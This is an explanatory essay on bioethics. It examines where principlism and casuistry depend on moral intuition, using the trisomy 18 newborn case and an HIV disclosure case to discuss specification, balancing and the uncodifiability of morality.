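# Where Principlism and Casuistry Depend on Moral Intuition

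## Principlism, casuistry and moral intuition

Principlism and casuistry are the two best-known methods for reaching moral decisions about patients. Principlists reason from four general principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Casuists compare a new case with earlier ones on which people already agree. Both methods belong to bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biomedical research. The most practical branch of bioethics is ethics consultation, in which a doctor, nurse or relative who is unsure what to do asks an ethicist for help with a real patient. A consultation has to end in a decision, often within days.

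The philosophers who moved into medical ethics in the early 1970s expected to apply a complete moral theory, such as utilitarianism (on which the right act is the one with the best results overall), directly to medical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, this phase was short, mainly because nobody could agree on which theory to apply. Principlism and casuistry avoid that disagreement by starting from principles or particular cases instead. A utilitarian and a Catholic may never agree on the foundations of ethics, yet both can accept that doctors should not harm their patients, or that a particular doctor acted wrongly in a particular case.

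Neither principlism nor casuistry can reach an answer by its rules alone. At some steps a person has to judge, and philosophers often call that judgment an intuition. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes Henry Richardson, a philosopher who wants bioethics to rely less on intuition, criticizing the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of intuitive weighing. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, holds that judgment is unavoidable wherever principles conflict, in ethics or in law.

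### The two methods

Beauchamp and Childress (1979), in *Principles of biomedical ethics*, built their account around the four principles, and the book became the standard text of the field. Its ninth edition (2026) came out the year after Tom Beauchamp's death. In Beauchamp's own short definitions, with a clinical example added to each, the principles are these:

- **Respect for autonomy:** respect the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. A surgeon does not operate on a competent adult who understands the operation and refuses it.
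- **Nonmaleficence:** avoid causing harm to others. An oncologist stops a drug that is damaging a patient's kidneys and doing nothing to the tumor.
- **Beneficence:** provide benefits, and balance them against risks and costs. A pediatrician gives a child with bacterial pneumonia an antibiotic, although it may upset her stomach.
- **Justice:** distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly. A transplant team offers a liver to the patient who needs it most urgently, whatever that patient earns.

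Nonmaleficence and beneficence are old ideas in medicine. Thomas Percival, the British physician who in 1803 published the first developed account of health care ethics, thought that a patient loses the right to the truth when the truth might kill him. Justice and respect for autonomy gained their present importance much later, according to Beauchamp, when bioethicists began to emphasize patients' rights more. A principlist today would describe Percival's example as a conflict between beneficence and respect for autonomy, and would not assume that beneficence takes priority.

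Principlism has no ranking of principles to settle such a conflict. Beauchamp describes the principles as stronger than rules of thumb and weaker than absolute requirements. Each states a firm obligation, which a person may set aside only when another obligation overrides it. Philosophers call such a principle *prima facie*, an idea that comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930. Ross was arguing against consequentialists, who held that an act is right because it produces the most good. Suppose you have promised to help someone move apartments, but you could do slightly more good by spending the day another way. A consequentialist has to say that you should break the promise. Ross thought this was plainly wrong in at least some such cases. He also thought consequentialists misdescribed why people keep promises, which is that they made them.

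Ross held that there are several basic duties and that none reduces to producing good results. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, lists seven: fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and nonmaleficence. Furlan counts six, because he puts fidelity and reparation under one heading. Three of the four medical principles are on Ross's list by name, and the fourth, respect for autonomy, is not.

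For Ross, a prima facie duty that loses a conflict was a real duty throughout and still counts in favor of the act that one did not do. The Latin phrase is a little misleading because it suggests a duty that appears to hold at first glance but may turn out not to exist. Furlan reports Brad Hooker's suggestion that *pro tanto*, "as far as this goes", would be more accurate. *Compassionate Principlism* retells Beauchamp and Childress's example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her at the end of her shift. If the patient is likely to die without her, she should stay. The promise still counts, however, and most people would think that she now owes her son an apology or another trip.

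Ross held that our prima facie duties are self-evident, as the axioms of mathematics are, so a person who properly understands them needs no proof. But he thought that what to do when duties conflict is never self-evident and cannot be derived from the duties and their weights. One must use judgment. Beauchamp and Childress adopted the structure of Ross's theory without the claim of self-evidence. They draw their principles from what they call the common morality, the norms that all reasonable people share. This gives a different reason to accept the principles but does not settle conflicts between them, so principlism also requires the judgment that Ross acknowledged.

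Casuistry is a method of moral reasoning that begins from cases. Its chief modern champions are Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin. A casuist first sets out the circumstances of the case: who was involved, what happened, when, where and how. The casuist then finds the relevant maxims, which *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* describes as pithy, rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth". Finally, the casuist compares the case with paradigm cases, which are similar cases with generally accepted solutions, and applies the verdict of the one it most resembles. Beauchamp likens this to case law, in which judges decide a new dispute by comparing it with earlier rulings, and rules develop gradually from their decisions. In casuistry, the settled cases carry the authority, and maxims do little more than point to the features worth noticing. *Ethical analysis in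 HTA of complex health interventions* reports the criticism that casuistry relies on subjective analogies and on intuitive judgment about the particular case.

### What "intuition" means

That complaint is hard to assess without knowing which sense of "intuitive" is meant, because writers on medical ethics use the word in at least three ways.

In research on clinical reasoning, "intuition" usually means a gut feeling. *Diagnosing intuition* finds no agreed definition in that literature, but it does find a widely shared contrast between intuitive thinking, which is fast, automatic, effortless and often based on emotion, and analytical thinking, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step. For example, a nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before anything shows on the monitor. Intuition in this sense is a psychological description of how a judgment comes about, and it applies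 to diagnoses as well as moral verdicts.

Moral philosophers more often use "intuition" to mean a judgment that a person does not infer from other judgments. If I judge an operation wrong because it breaks a hospital rule and breaking hospital rules is wrong, I have inferred that judgment. I could instead consider the operation, with all I know about it, and judge it wrong without inferring this from anything else. An intuition in this sense need not be quick. Bedke cites an example from Robert Audi, a contemporary intuitionist, that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Most people need a moment to see that this is possible (she could carry her daughter's embryo), but on Audi's view, once they understand the proposition properly, their understanding is enough to justify believing it. An uninferred judgment about a patient may likewise come after an hour's thought. Bedke follows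 the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in not counting hunches, guesses, blind impulses and vague sentiments as intuitions, even when they are uninferred.

Some philosophers define intuition even more narrowly, as a state in which something *seems* true. Something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it, just as a stick half in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. This distinction rarely matters for decisions about patients, because a clinician has to act on what she judges to be true, not on what merely seems true to her.

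Finally, there are considered judgments, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. Beauchamp describes them as the moral convictions we are most confident in and believe to be least biased, and one of his examples is the principle that prohibits racial discrimination. Furlan lists Beauchamp's four conditions: the judgment is a moral one, the person making it is impartial, that person is competent to make it, and it applies equally to all relevantly similar cases. A considered judgment can be about a single case or about a principle. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* opens with an example of why someone might want to screen her convictions in this way. A person thinking about abortion may suspect that her beliefs reflect a religious education she has since rejected, or that her feminist sympathies make her insufficiently sensitive to the status of the fetus. She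 does better to start from related beliefs she is more confident in.

The three meanings overlap, which is probably why writers switch between them. Beauchamp says that considered judgments are justified without the support of argument, which brings them close to the philosopher's uninferred judgment. But a gut feeling need not have passed any filter, and neither need a tired doctor's uninferred judgment. An argument against one kind therefore does not automatically count against the others. Evidence that quick emotional reactions mislead people is little reason to doubt judgments that took an hour. Likewise, the good standing of the conviction that racial discrimination is wrong does not justify somebody's view of whether to operate tonight. Unless otherwise stated, "intuition" below means a moral judgment that the person does not infer from other judgments.

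Many bioethicists want decisions to be supported by discursive justification, meaning reasons that one can state to others, and not by intuition alone. A doctor provides this when she tells a family, "We advise against the operation because it is very unlikely to work and recovery will be painful." If she can only repeat that the operation would be wrong, she hasn't justified her judgment in this sense, even if it is correct. The demand for reasons makes sense in a hospital, where the people who must live with a decision are seldom the people who made it.

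A judgment can be both intuitive and open to discursive justification, because calling it intuitive describes how a person reached it, while a justification is what she or anyone else can say for it. In *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, DeMarco and Ford (2006) give the example of a health professional who saves a life but causes some minor and temporary suffering. The professional might have acted from habit and be unable to justify the decision when asked, even though good reasons for it are available. DeMarco and Ford conclude that philosophers call too many judgments intuitive. On the definition adopted here, however, the professional's judgment may well be an intuition that somebody could also defend with reasons.

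### A newborn with trisomy 18

One case shows where the two methods require judgment. In 1990 Richardson described a severely malformed newborn whose parents ask the doctors to withhold nutrition and hydration. Carson Strong, a bioethicist who defends casuistry, thought this description left out too many morally relevant details, and in 2000 he replaced it with a fuller one. In Strong's version, as DeMarco and Ford report it, the infant is a girl with trisomy 18, a syndrome caused by an extra copy of chromosome 18. She has serious heart defects and esophageal atresia, which means her esophagus does not extend to her stomach, so she cannot feed by mouth unless surgeons repair it. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she does, she will have severe mental deficits. Her parents want neither the surgery nor continued nutrition and hydration.

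Strong set the 10% figure as part of his case. DeMarco and Ford point out that a real consultation might add a lot of information. Some parents will have read on the internet about children with trisomy 18 who reached their teens, and a scan may show that the usual heart defects are absent. Such details could change what one ought to do, but with the facts as Strong gives them, the decision still needs judgment at three places.

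The principle of beneficence requires doctors to benefit their patients. For most infants with a blocked esophagus, surgery is clearly a benefit. For this one, a doctor might think that some months of life with her family would be good for her, while a colleague might think that the operation would only add pain to a short life. Both accept that they should benefit the infant, but they disagree about what that requires, and the principle is too general to settle the disagreement.

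Now suppose the staff agree that surgery would do the newborn some good, but her parents still refuse it. Principlism does not rank these considerations, so the staff must judge whether the refusal outweighs the benefit. Respect for autonomy, as Beauchamp defines it, concerns people who can make decisions, and a newborn cannot. The parents' claim to decide for her therefore needs a further norm about who may speak for a patient or, as Richardson has it, about respecting the reasonable choices of parents.

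A casuist would ask which settled case this one most resembles. Strong offers two, both involving infants with the same defect of the esophagus. In the first, the infant has a fairly mild chromosomal condition, and the doctors should operate despite the parents' objection. In the second, the infant is anencephalic, born without most of the brain, and the parents may refuse surgery. The girl with trisomy 18 resembles each infant in some way, and a casuist has to judge which resemblance matters more.

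The philosopher J. K. Davis brought these three points together in a 2007 paper, *Intuition and the Junctures of Judgment in Decision Procedures for Clinical Ethics*. A decision procedure is an ordered set of steps meant to lead from the facts of a case to a moral verdict, and a juncture is a step at which the rules leave the answer open. Davis names three: a principle may be indeterminate, principles may conflict, and it may be unclear which paradigm case the present case most resembles. Davis argues that people need intuition at each juncture and can sometimes be justified in relying on it.

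Some guidance for caregivers explicitly allows for moral intuition. *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making*, which concerns dementia care, traces moral uncertainty to two sources. Caregivers may not know which principles are relevant (a slightly different problem from not knowing what a principle requires), or the relevant principles may conflict. The framework has no fixed ranking of principles, so caregivers have to do the balancing themselves, and it says they may sometimes have "clear intuitions" about which principle comes first.

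## Deciding what a general principle requires in a case

A doctor can accept the principle of beneficence and still not know whether it requires surgery for the girl with trisomy 18. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert thought this problem was typical. In a 1990 article, they argued that the four principles do not guide action and are merely names for collections of considerations, some only superficially related. They coined the word "principlism" in that article as a criticism. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, follows the dispute from there to the eighth edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book, which contains their fullest reply.

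### The charge against the principles

Clouser and Gert compared the four principles with those of the major moral theories. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for utilitarianism, so a utilitarian who is unsure what it requires can use the theory to try to work out which act would have the best results. Kant's categorical imperative and Rawls's two principles of justice also have theories behind them. In Clouser and Gert's view, Beauchamp and Childress borrowed autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from Rawls without the accompanying theories, leaving a list of reminders that "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

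Their plainest example is justice, a principle that recommends fair distribution without specifying what makes a distribution fair. A transplant team could cite it to justify giving a liver either to the sickest patient or to the patient who would live longest with it.

Respect for autonomy has more content, but how far it extends is unclear. Gert and his later coauthors complained that it mixes prohibitions on deceiving and coercing patients, which a doctor can always obey, with the aim of promoting patients' autonomy, which no doctor can pursue without limit. Beauchamp and Childress reply that doctors must have some positive duties, because a doctor who gives patients no information cannot keep them free from manipulation. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how long a doctor should spend helping a hesitant patient think.

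Tapper and Millett (2014) point out in *Is Professional Ethics Grounded in General Ethical Principles?* that a general principle covers everyone, so "respect autonomy" applies to the surgeon's choices as much as to the patient's. Medical ethics needs the conclusion that the patient has the final say when the two disagree, which requires a further premise about their relationship. That premise might be that people with superior knowledge, such as doctors, owe special beneficence to people without it. But Tapper and Millett doubt that people generally recognize this duty, so somebody would have to argue for it.

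Beauchamp and Childress concede much of this. They write that their principles "order, classify, and group moral norms that require additional content". But they deny that anyone ever has only a principle to work from. A doctor who asks what beneficence requires can also draw on her moral intuitions, the norms she shares with everybody else, the law and the rules of her profession, and over time she can bring these into agreement with one another. Annoni thinks this explains where the content comes from but not why one way of filling in a principle is legitimate and another isn't. The account also still relies on intuition, since the doctor's moral intuitions are part of what she starts with.

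### Richardson's specification

The most careful attempt to fill in the principles is Henry Richardson's. In 1990, and again in 2000, he proposed that people faced with a vague or conflicting norm should make it more specific. The process is called specification, and so is the more definite norm that results. Furlan sets out three conditions that the new norm must meet:

1. Every act that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one. Richardson calls this extensional narrowing. To apply the test, one treats both norms as if they had no exceptions.
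2. The new norm adds clauses of substance, on what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Changing the norm's logical form or simply creating an exception is not enough.
3. The added clauses are relevant to the old norm.

"Relieve patients' pain after surgery with the lowest dose that works" is a specification of the norm "relieve patients' pain". Anyone who follows the specific norm also follows the general one, and the added clauses concern when and how to relieve pain. "Relieve patients' pain and keep the ward tidy" is not a specification, because tidiness has nothing to do with the original norm.

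Specification is supposed to help with conflicts as well as vagueness. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would benefit her. One can qualify the autonomy norm with a clause about competence, and the beneficence norm with clauses about how large and how certain the benefit must be. If this works, the two norms no longer conflict. Richardson expected that once people had specified their norms adequately for a context, they would often see what to do by simple inspection.

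In 1992 the philosopher David DeGrazia brought the idea into medical ethics under the name "specified principlism". He described a body of norms, from general principles to detailed rules, and proposed defending them by showing that the whole is coherent. Beauchamp and Childress soon made specification part of their own method. DeGrazia has since changed his starting points. In *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) begin with two fundamental values, well-being and respect for persons, and specify them into mid-level principles. They intend the theory to cover every area of life, and their arguments for it and its more detailed specifications take up the rest of a book.

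### Two specifications under test

Beauchamp and Childress cite the rule that doctors should follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant as a typical specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which a person states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The rule sounds like exactly what respect for autonomy requires of a doctor whose patient is unconscious.

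But suppose the patient wrote in her directive that she did not want a ventilator, later changed her mind, and lost consciousness before she could revise it. The directive is still clear and relevant. A doctor who follows it satisfies the new norm but fails to respect the patient's autonomy, so the norm does not meet the narrowing condition. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, in which DeMarco and Ford compare specification with its rivals, uses this kind of case to explain Richardson's own criticism of the norm, which was that connecting respect for autonomy with following directives takes a fairly complex argument.

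An obvious repair is to add "unless she has since changed her mind", but then somebody has to decide what counts as changing one's mind. If the patient told a nurse, on a frightening night, that she wanted doctors to try everything, she may have been making a decision or panicking. A further clause could cover remarks made in distress, but people who disagree about her remark will probably disagree about the clause too.

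Richardson devised his own example for the malformed newborn whose case Strong later expanded. He divides the norm that one should not directly kill innocent persons into parts. Under the divided norm, it is generally wrong to directly kill an innocent human being who is already self-conscious, or one who could become self-conscious and "would not be better off dead". It is not generally wrong to directly kill an innocent human being who fits neither description.

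Now apply this to the girl with trisomy 18. She is a newborn, so she has not attained self-consciousness. She may have the potential for it, although Strong's description, which predicts severe mental deficits, does not settle the matter. If she does, everything turns on whether she would be better off dead. But the staff were already asking whether a longer life would be good for her. The specified norm gives that question back to them in other words. (They might also disagree about whether withholding nutrition is "directly" killing her.)

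Richardson recognized that "better off dead" is vague. He tried to avoid the problem by specifying the norm about parents instead, so that doctors should respect parents' reasonable choices as long as those choices respect the child's rights. Strong asked what those rights are. If the girl has a right to the operation, her parents may not refuse it, but if she doesn't, perhaps they may. DeMarco and Ford add that the norm automatically puts any right of the child above the parents' wishes, although few rights are absolute.

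Shea (2020) argues in *Principlism's Balancing Act* that specification always involves an appeal to human goods and evils, and that principlism has no theory of what these are. This diagnosis fits the killing norm well, since a theory of well-being would help the staff interpret "better off dead". If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, they should estimate how much pain and comfort the girl will have. If relationships matter in themselves, they should also consider what being loved by her family is worth to her, even if she understands little of it. But they would still have to choose a theory, and then judge how the girl's life would go by its standards.

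### Choosing among specifications

A specification can satisfy Richardson's conditions without being correct. "Accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment" narrows the principle of respect for autonomy by specifying whose choices count and which ones. "Accept a competent patient's refusal of burdensome treatment" narrows it further. Both add relevant, substantive clauses, but they differ over a competent woman who refuses a simple transfusion and will die without it. Only the first requires her doctors to accept the refusal.

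Furlan also doubts Richardson's claim that specification can change a norm's content while preserving the old norm. Suppose respect for autonomy requires doctors to accept a refusal of surgery, and beneficence requires them to operate. No act satisfies both norms. If any act that satisfies the new norms must also satisfy the old ones, then no act can satisfy both new norms either, so narrowing them can't remove the conflict. Someone has to restrict one of the norms so that it no longer applies to the case, for example by limiting the autonomy norm to competent patients when this patient is confused. Richardson could reply that doctors who then operate don't violate the restricted norm, and that the old one never held without exception. That is a fair reply, but resolving the conflict then depends on deciding where a norm stops applying, which the three conditions don't settle.

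Beauchamp and Childress, like DeGrazia, appeal to coherence to guide the choice between specifications. They think people should prefer the one that best fits their other principles and considered judgments, after adjusting each to the others in reflective equilibrium. The bioethicist John Arras found this disappointing in practice. Furlan reports that Arras thought such appeals often amount to advising people to assess all the relevant arguments carefully, which no one would dispute. Coherence does rule out some specifications. For example, a hospital that accepts refusals of transfusion only from Jehovah's Witnesses owes an explanation. But two people who begin with different convictions about the value of life can each arrive at a coherent set of norms.

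In their later work, Gert and his coauthors pressed the objection that two people can specify the same principle, reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have followed the method. They also worried that specification makes morality less public. If every institution decides for itself what "respect for autonomy" means, a patient entering a hospital can't know what the principle requires there.

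According to Annoni, their own method has two steps. The first is to describe the case using only morally relevant features that everybody can understand. The second is to ask what would follow if everyone knew that people were allowed to act this way in such cases. The act is strongly justified if all moral agents would favor allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree. This method is more definite than an instruction to specify, but people can dispute the list of relevant features. Gert's list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, includes whether someone breaks a moral rule intentionally or only knowingly, and some philosophers deny that this difference matters. It might well matter to a doctor who foresees that the girl with trisomy 18 will die without nutrition but does not aim at her death. The method would probably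 classify the act in her case as controversial, and the doctors would still have to decide what to do.

A specification can also hide the judgment that went into it. DeMarco and Ford stress that a specified norm gives the conclusion of an argument without the argument itself. A nurse who consults the killing norm sees that self-consciousness matters but not why. If she questions the norm, she needs the original reasoning, which may not be available. DeMarco and Ford think doctors would do better to weigh the competing considerations openly each time.

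### Why another rule does not complete the task

After a hospital agrees on its specifications, its staff must still recognize the cases to which they apply. Beauchamp specified the norm about parents' refusals so that doctors must respect a refusal unless it constitutes abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. He had in mind Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood products that their child needs, and most doctors would readily call that neglect. It is less clear whether it is neglect to refuse an operation on an infant who has a 10% chance of surviving her first year. A definition of neglect might help, but someone would still have to judge whether the refusal fits it.

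Kant saw that this could go on forever. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he argued that if we needed a rule to tell us whether something falls under a rule, we would need another rule to apply that one, and so on. At some point a person must simply see that the case fits. Kant called this ability judgment and thought that people could practice it but not learn it from instruction. One of his examples was a physician who knows many excellent rules of medicine and still stumbles in applying them. (This regress concerns how to apply a rule. There is a separate one about how to justify a belief.)

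Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point with arithmetic. A teacher shows a pupil the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and tells him to continue by adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. His answer is consistent with the examples, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too. Most people do continue the series correctly, so their understanding must go beyond the examples and formulas they were given.

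The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced a more ordinary kind of uncertainty to general words, which have both clear and doubtful instances. He called this feature open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates. Furlan suggests that the enthusiasm for specification resembles what Hart called formalism, the hope that better-written rules will make discretion unnecessary. Hart rejected formalism, but he also rejected the skeptic's view that rules settle nothing, since nobody seriously doubts that the ban applies to cars.

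Alasdair MacIntyre went further than Hart. He observed that people who disagree about moral rules often agree readily about concrete cases, and inferred that we cannot first grasp the rules and then work out how to apply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, he held that no rule exists apart from its application. His observation does not quite establish that, because people may accept different rules that give the same verdict in most cases. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian may both condemn lying to a patient.

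The regress shows that applying any set of rules takes judgment that the rules themselves don't supply, whether the rules are for adding two or for medical ethics. It does not show that applying rules is usually difficult, or that the judgment is moral. A nurse told to "give 5 milligrams at noon" has to recognize noon, but she needs no moral intuition to do so. Recognizing neglect is different, because calling a refusal neglect already criticizes it. How much moral intuition is still needed after specification therefore depends on whether people can keep specifying a norm until all its terms are purely descriptive.

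### Whether anyone could write morality down in full

Some philosophers argue that no finite and usable set of rules can fully state how moral properties depend on nonmoral facts. Furlan defends this view, called the uncodifiability thesis. John McDowell argued for it by considering evaluative words in general, and Furlan illustrates it with kindness. It may be kind to sit with a frightened patient, to leave a tired one alone, to make a joke or to keep quiet. Someone who did not already understand kindness could study a long list of such acts, described without moral words, and still not know what else belonged on it. McDowell thought that however carefully people wrote down what virtue requires, they would meet cases in which following the code mechanically struck them as wrong, even though they had not changed their minds.

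Jonathan Dancy's argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on what other features are present. The fact that a treatment will prolong life normally counts in its favor. Dancy could say that the same fact counts against the treatment when the patient is in severe pain that nobody can relieve. A follower of Ross would say that it still counts in favor but that the pain outweighs it. The two might well recommend the same thing, but they disagree about whether one can know in advance which way a consideration will count.

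Holism alone does not defeat specification, as Furlan admits, because one can write the conditions into the norm: prolonging life counts in favor of treatment when doctors can control the pain. Furlan also argues that nonmoral facts can combine in infinitely many ways, so no finite principle could cover them all. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "divisible by two" does for numbers. Furlan needs the stronger claim that moral verdicts follow no pattern that one could state in nonmoral terms.

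Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attack that claim. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could not do if right acts had no descriptive pattern in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* similarly argues that the success of good moral judges would be inexplicable unless they had at least implicit knowledge of regularities connecting moral and nonmoral features, and that moral principles state those regularities. Furlan answers that a real pattern can have exceptions. For example, nearly all crows are black, but this does not guarantee that the next one will be.

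Furlan's answer preserves the thesis but also gives some support to principles. If reliable trends connect the facts of a case with its verdict, then principles that state those trends are worth having, and prima facie principles were never meant to do more. But knowing a regularity implicitly is not the same as having a written rule that a hospital could use. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that the arguments for uncodifiability may show only that human beings cannot formulate principles complex enough. Whether he or Furlan is right hardly matters for ethics consultation, because if no one can write the complete rules, someone has to judge cases without them.

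Furlan adds that complete rules would be of little use even if we had them. He compares them to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. Specified norms would conflict with one another and need further specification. They would also need constant revision as new medical situations arose, and a norm detailed enough to settle every case might cover only one. Some philosophers prefer to add a general proviso, such as "other things being normal, do not lie". This keeps the norm short, but people then have to judge whether things are normal.

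### What partial specification can do

Few principlists aim at a complete code. Beauchamp and Childress accept that specification must stop somewhere and that some dilemmas may remain. Furlan doubts that they can justify where they stop, because if the goal is to close the gap between principles and decisions, specification must continue until there is a rule for every kind of case. But specification can have a more modest goal. The rule "Operate on an infant when surgery will probably give her many years of conscious life" does not settle whether to operate on the girl with trisomy 18. It does settle what to do for most infants with a blocked esophagus, and it requires the staff to find out about the girl's likely survival and awareness before they argue about anything else.

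Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp draw a similar lesson from Wittgenstein, that all principles are somewhat indeterminate but people with practical wisdom can still understand and act on them. A Kantian or a utilitarian can therefore keep her principles while accepting that nobody can codify morality completely. Richardson's position is closer to this view than his hope for decisions by "simple inspection" suggests. In *Moral Reasoning*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that moral judgment must be "responsible to moral principles yet cannot be straightforwardly derived from them".

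Giving up principles does not avoid the problem either. Rauprich (2011), in *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, defends specification against Strong, who thought casuistry resolved cases better, and finds that the two methods have similar structures and functions. Rauprich concludes that any applied ethics must determine which facts of a case are morally relevant, and so needs specification or something closely related to it. He thinks Beauchamp and Childress concede too much to their critics. Jonsen, a casuist, largely agrees and holds that specification and the analysis of cases need each other. If they are right, the difficulty of moving from general norms to particular facts is not unique to principlism. The difficulty is no smaller for that, because specification may still depend on intuition even if applied ethics cannot do without it.

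Beauchamp says that principles keep judgments principled while leaving the agent discretion, and that using them skillfully depends on character and moral insight. On his account, a judgment is not arbitrary if it stays within what the principles demand. This standard rules out the judgment of a surgeon who wants to operate on the girl for practice, or of parents who refuse only because the hospital is far away. But it does not settle a disagreement between two doctors about whether surgery would be good for her, because both are trying to benefit her.

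## Weighing principles that conflict

When the staff decide whether the benefit of surgery for the girl with trisomy 18 outweighs her parents' refusal, they are doing what principlists call balancing. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes Beauchamp and Childress, who define balancing as "reasoning about which moral norms should prevail" when norms conflict. According to Furlan, they relied on balancing in the first few editions of their book. After they adopted specification, they kept balancing for the conflicts that specification could not prevent.

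### A verdict without a new rule

A person who balances begins with the norms that apply to a case and the facts that affect how much each norm matters there. In the girl's case, according to DeMarco and Ford in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, the staff should consider the parents' moral authority, the severity of her condition, the chance that treatment will work, her likely quality of life, and how uncertain they are about each of these. The staff then reach a verdict about this infant without changing any of the norms, including the one they override.

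DeMarco and Ford say that balancing *resolves* a conflict by deciding which norm dominates, while specification tries to *dissolve* it by rewriting the norms so that they no longer clash. A hospital can apply a specified rule to the next infant without repeating the argument. If it balanced instead, it has to balance again, although its staff may keep a rule of thumb from the first case. DeMarco and Ford think such a rule should show how the norms were weighed. For example, doctors might treat a child over her parents' religious objections because she will certainly die otherwise and the treatment carries little burden or risk. Readers can then see that a smaller benefit or a heavier burden might change the answer.

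Beauchamp notes that when obligations conflict, people can often meet part of each. The staff might keep feeding the girl for a few more days while her parents consult a second surgeon, and then do as the parents decide.

### Conditions for overriding a principle

The sixth edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book (2009) sets six conditions for overriding a principle, so a doctor may not override one merely because another seems weightier to her. Clarinval and Biller-Andorno (2014), in *Challenging Operations*, recommend these conditions to humanitarian aid workers who must weigh conflicting principles. One of Beauchamp and Childress's own cases is useful for testing the conditions. A man has taken an HIV test but does not want to know the result. His doctor knows that it is positive, and that he may continue to have unsafe sex if he can tell himself he is healthy. Telling him would infringe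 his autonomy in order to protect his partners.

| Condition | What the doctor can check | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons favor the overriding norm over the infringed one | Whether he has partners at risk | Whether their safety matters more than his wish not to know |
| The infringement has a realistic prospect of achieving its moral objective | How often people change their behavior after a positive result | How likely success has to be |
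| No morally preferable alternative is available | Whether advice about safe sex would protect his partners equally well | Which of the alternatives is morally preferable |
| The infringement is the least that will achieve the goal | Whether she could tell him less | How to compare infringements of different kinds |
| The doctor has minimized the bad effects | Whether she has arranged treatment and support | Which bad effects to reduce if she cannot reduce them all |
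| The doctor has treated everyone affected impartially | Whether she tells other patients in his position | Which differences between patients are relevant |

The conditions about prospects of success and bad effects are mostly factual, but comparing alternatives takes more moral judgment than the wording suggests. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, discuss a similar requirement that Childress and his colleagues proposed for public health. In their example, officials should pay tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment if that works as well as locking them up until they are cured. Almost everyone would agree, but they would be relying on the moral view that detention is worse than a payment.

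The philosopher Tom Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, argues that the conditions do not help with weighing at all. He was writing about the fourth edition (1994), which had five conditions and did not mention impartiality. In his view, the demand for better reasons to act on the overriding norm begs the question, because the doctor wanted to know which norm had the better reasons behind it. The other conditions help her find out whether she can avoid or reduce the conflict. If she meets them all, she has learned that the conflict is real, but she still has to decide which norm should prevail.

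Tomlinson illustrates this with laws in several American states that once required couples to take an HIV test before marriage. Beauchamp and Childress opposed these laws because voluntary testing finds nearly all the same infections more efficiently, there was no evidence that the compulsory tests prevented illness, and counseling protects spouses and future children better. Someone can accept this argument without deciding whether autonomy matters more than preventing harm, since compulsory testing does worse on both counts. The argument does not help decide whether to require testing for a disease that only compulsory testing could control.

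Tomlinson is right about the logic, but he makes the conditions sound less useful than they are. Many apparent conflicts in a hospital probably disappear once somebody looks for an alternative. The later condition on impartiality also excludes some verdicts, such as telling poor patients their results while respecting the wishes of rich ones. But a doctor could satisfy it by always telling patients or by never telling them. Beauchamp and Childress conclude that the doctor in the HIV case was right to tell the man, given the possible consequences, and Tomlinson points out that they give no further reason.

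### Giving reasons for a weight

DeMarco and Ford distinguish intuitive balancing, in which a person decides that one value matters more than another without giving reasons, from deliberative balancing, in which she gives reasons. Beauchamp and Childress accept balancing as a justification only when adequate reasons accompany it, although they admit that some intuitive weighting is unavoidable.

It is hard to say what counts as a reason for giving a principle a particular weight. Beauchamp and Childress describe a physician who breaks her promise to take her son to the library because a patient will probably die without her. They think she has a good and sufficient reason. Tomlinson objects that this is a reason for breaking the promise, not for thinking that saving a life outweighs keeping a promise. Nobody asks for a reason to think that, because nobody doubts it. But when people disagree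 about the weights, he says, repeating that a life is at stake only restates one side of the dispute.

In a later version of the example, the physician considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go another day, and whether a colleague could take the patient. These considerations bear on the weights because she can keep most of her promise tomorrow but cannot undo a death. She might have no answer if asked why a permanent loss matters more than a temporary one, but the reasons she has already given would still have some value. Tomlinson therefore goes too far when he concludes that balancing judgments have no reasons behind them.

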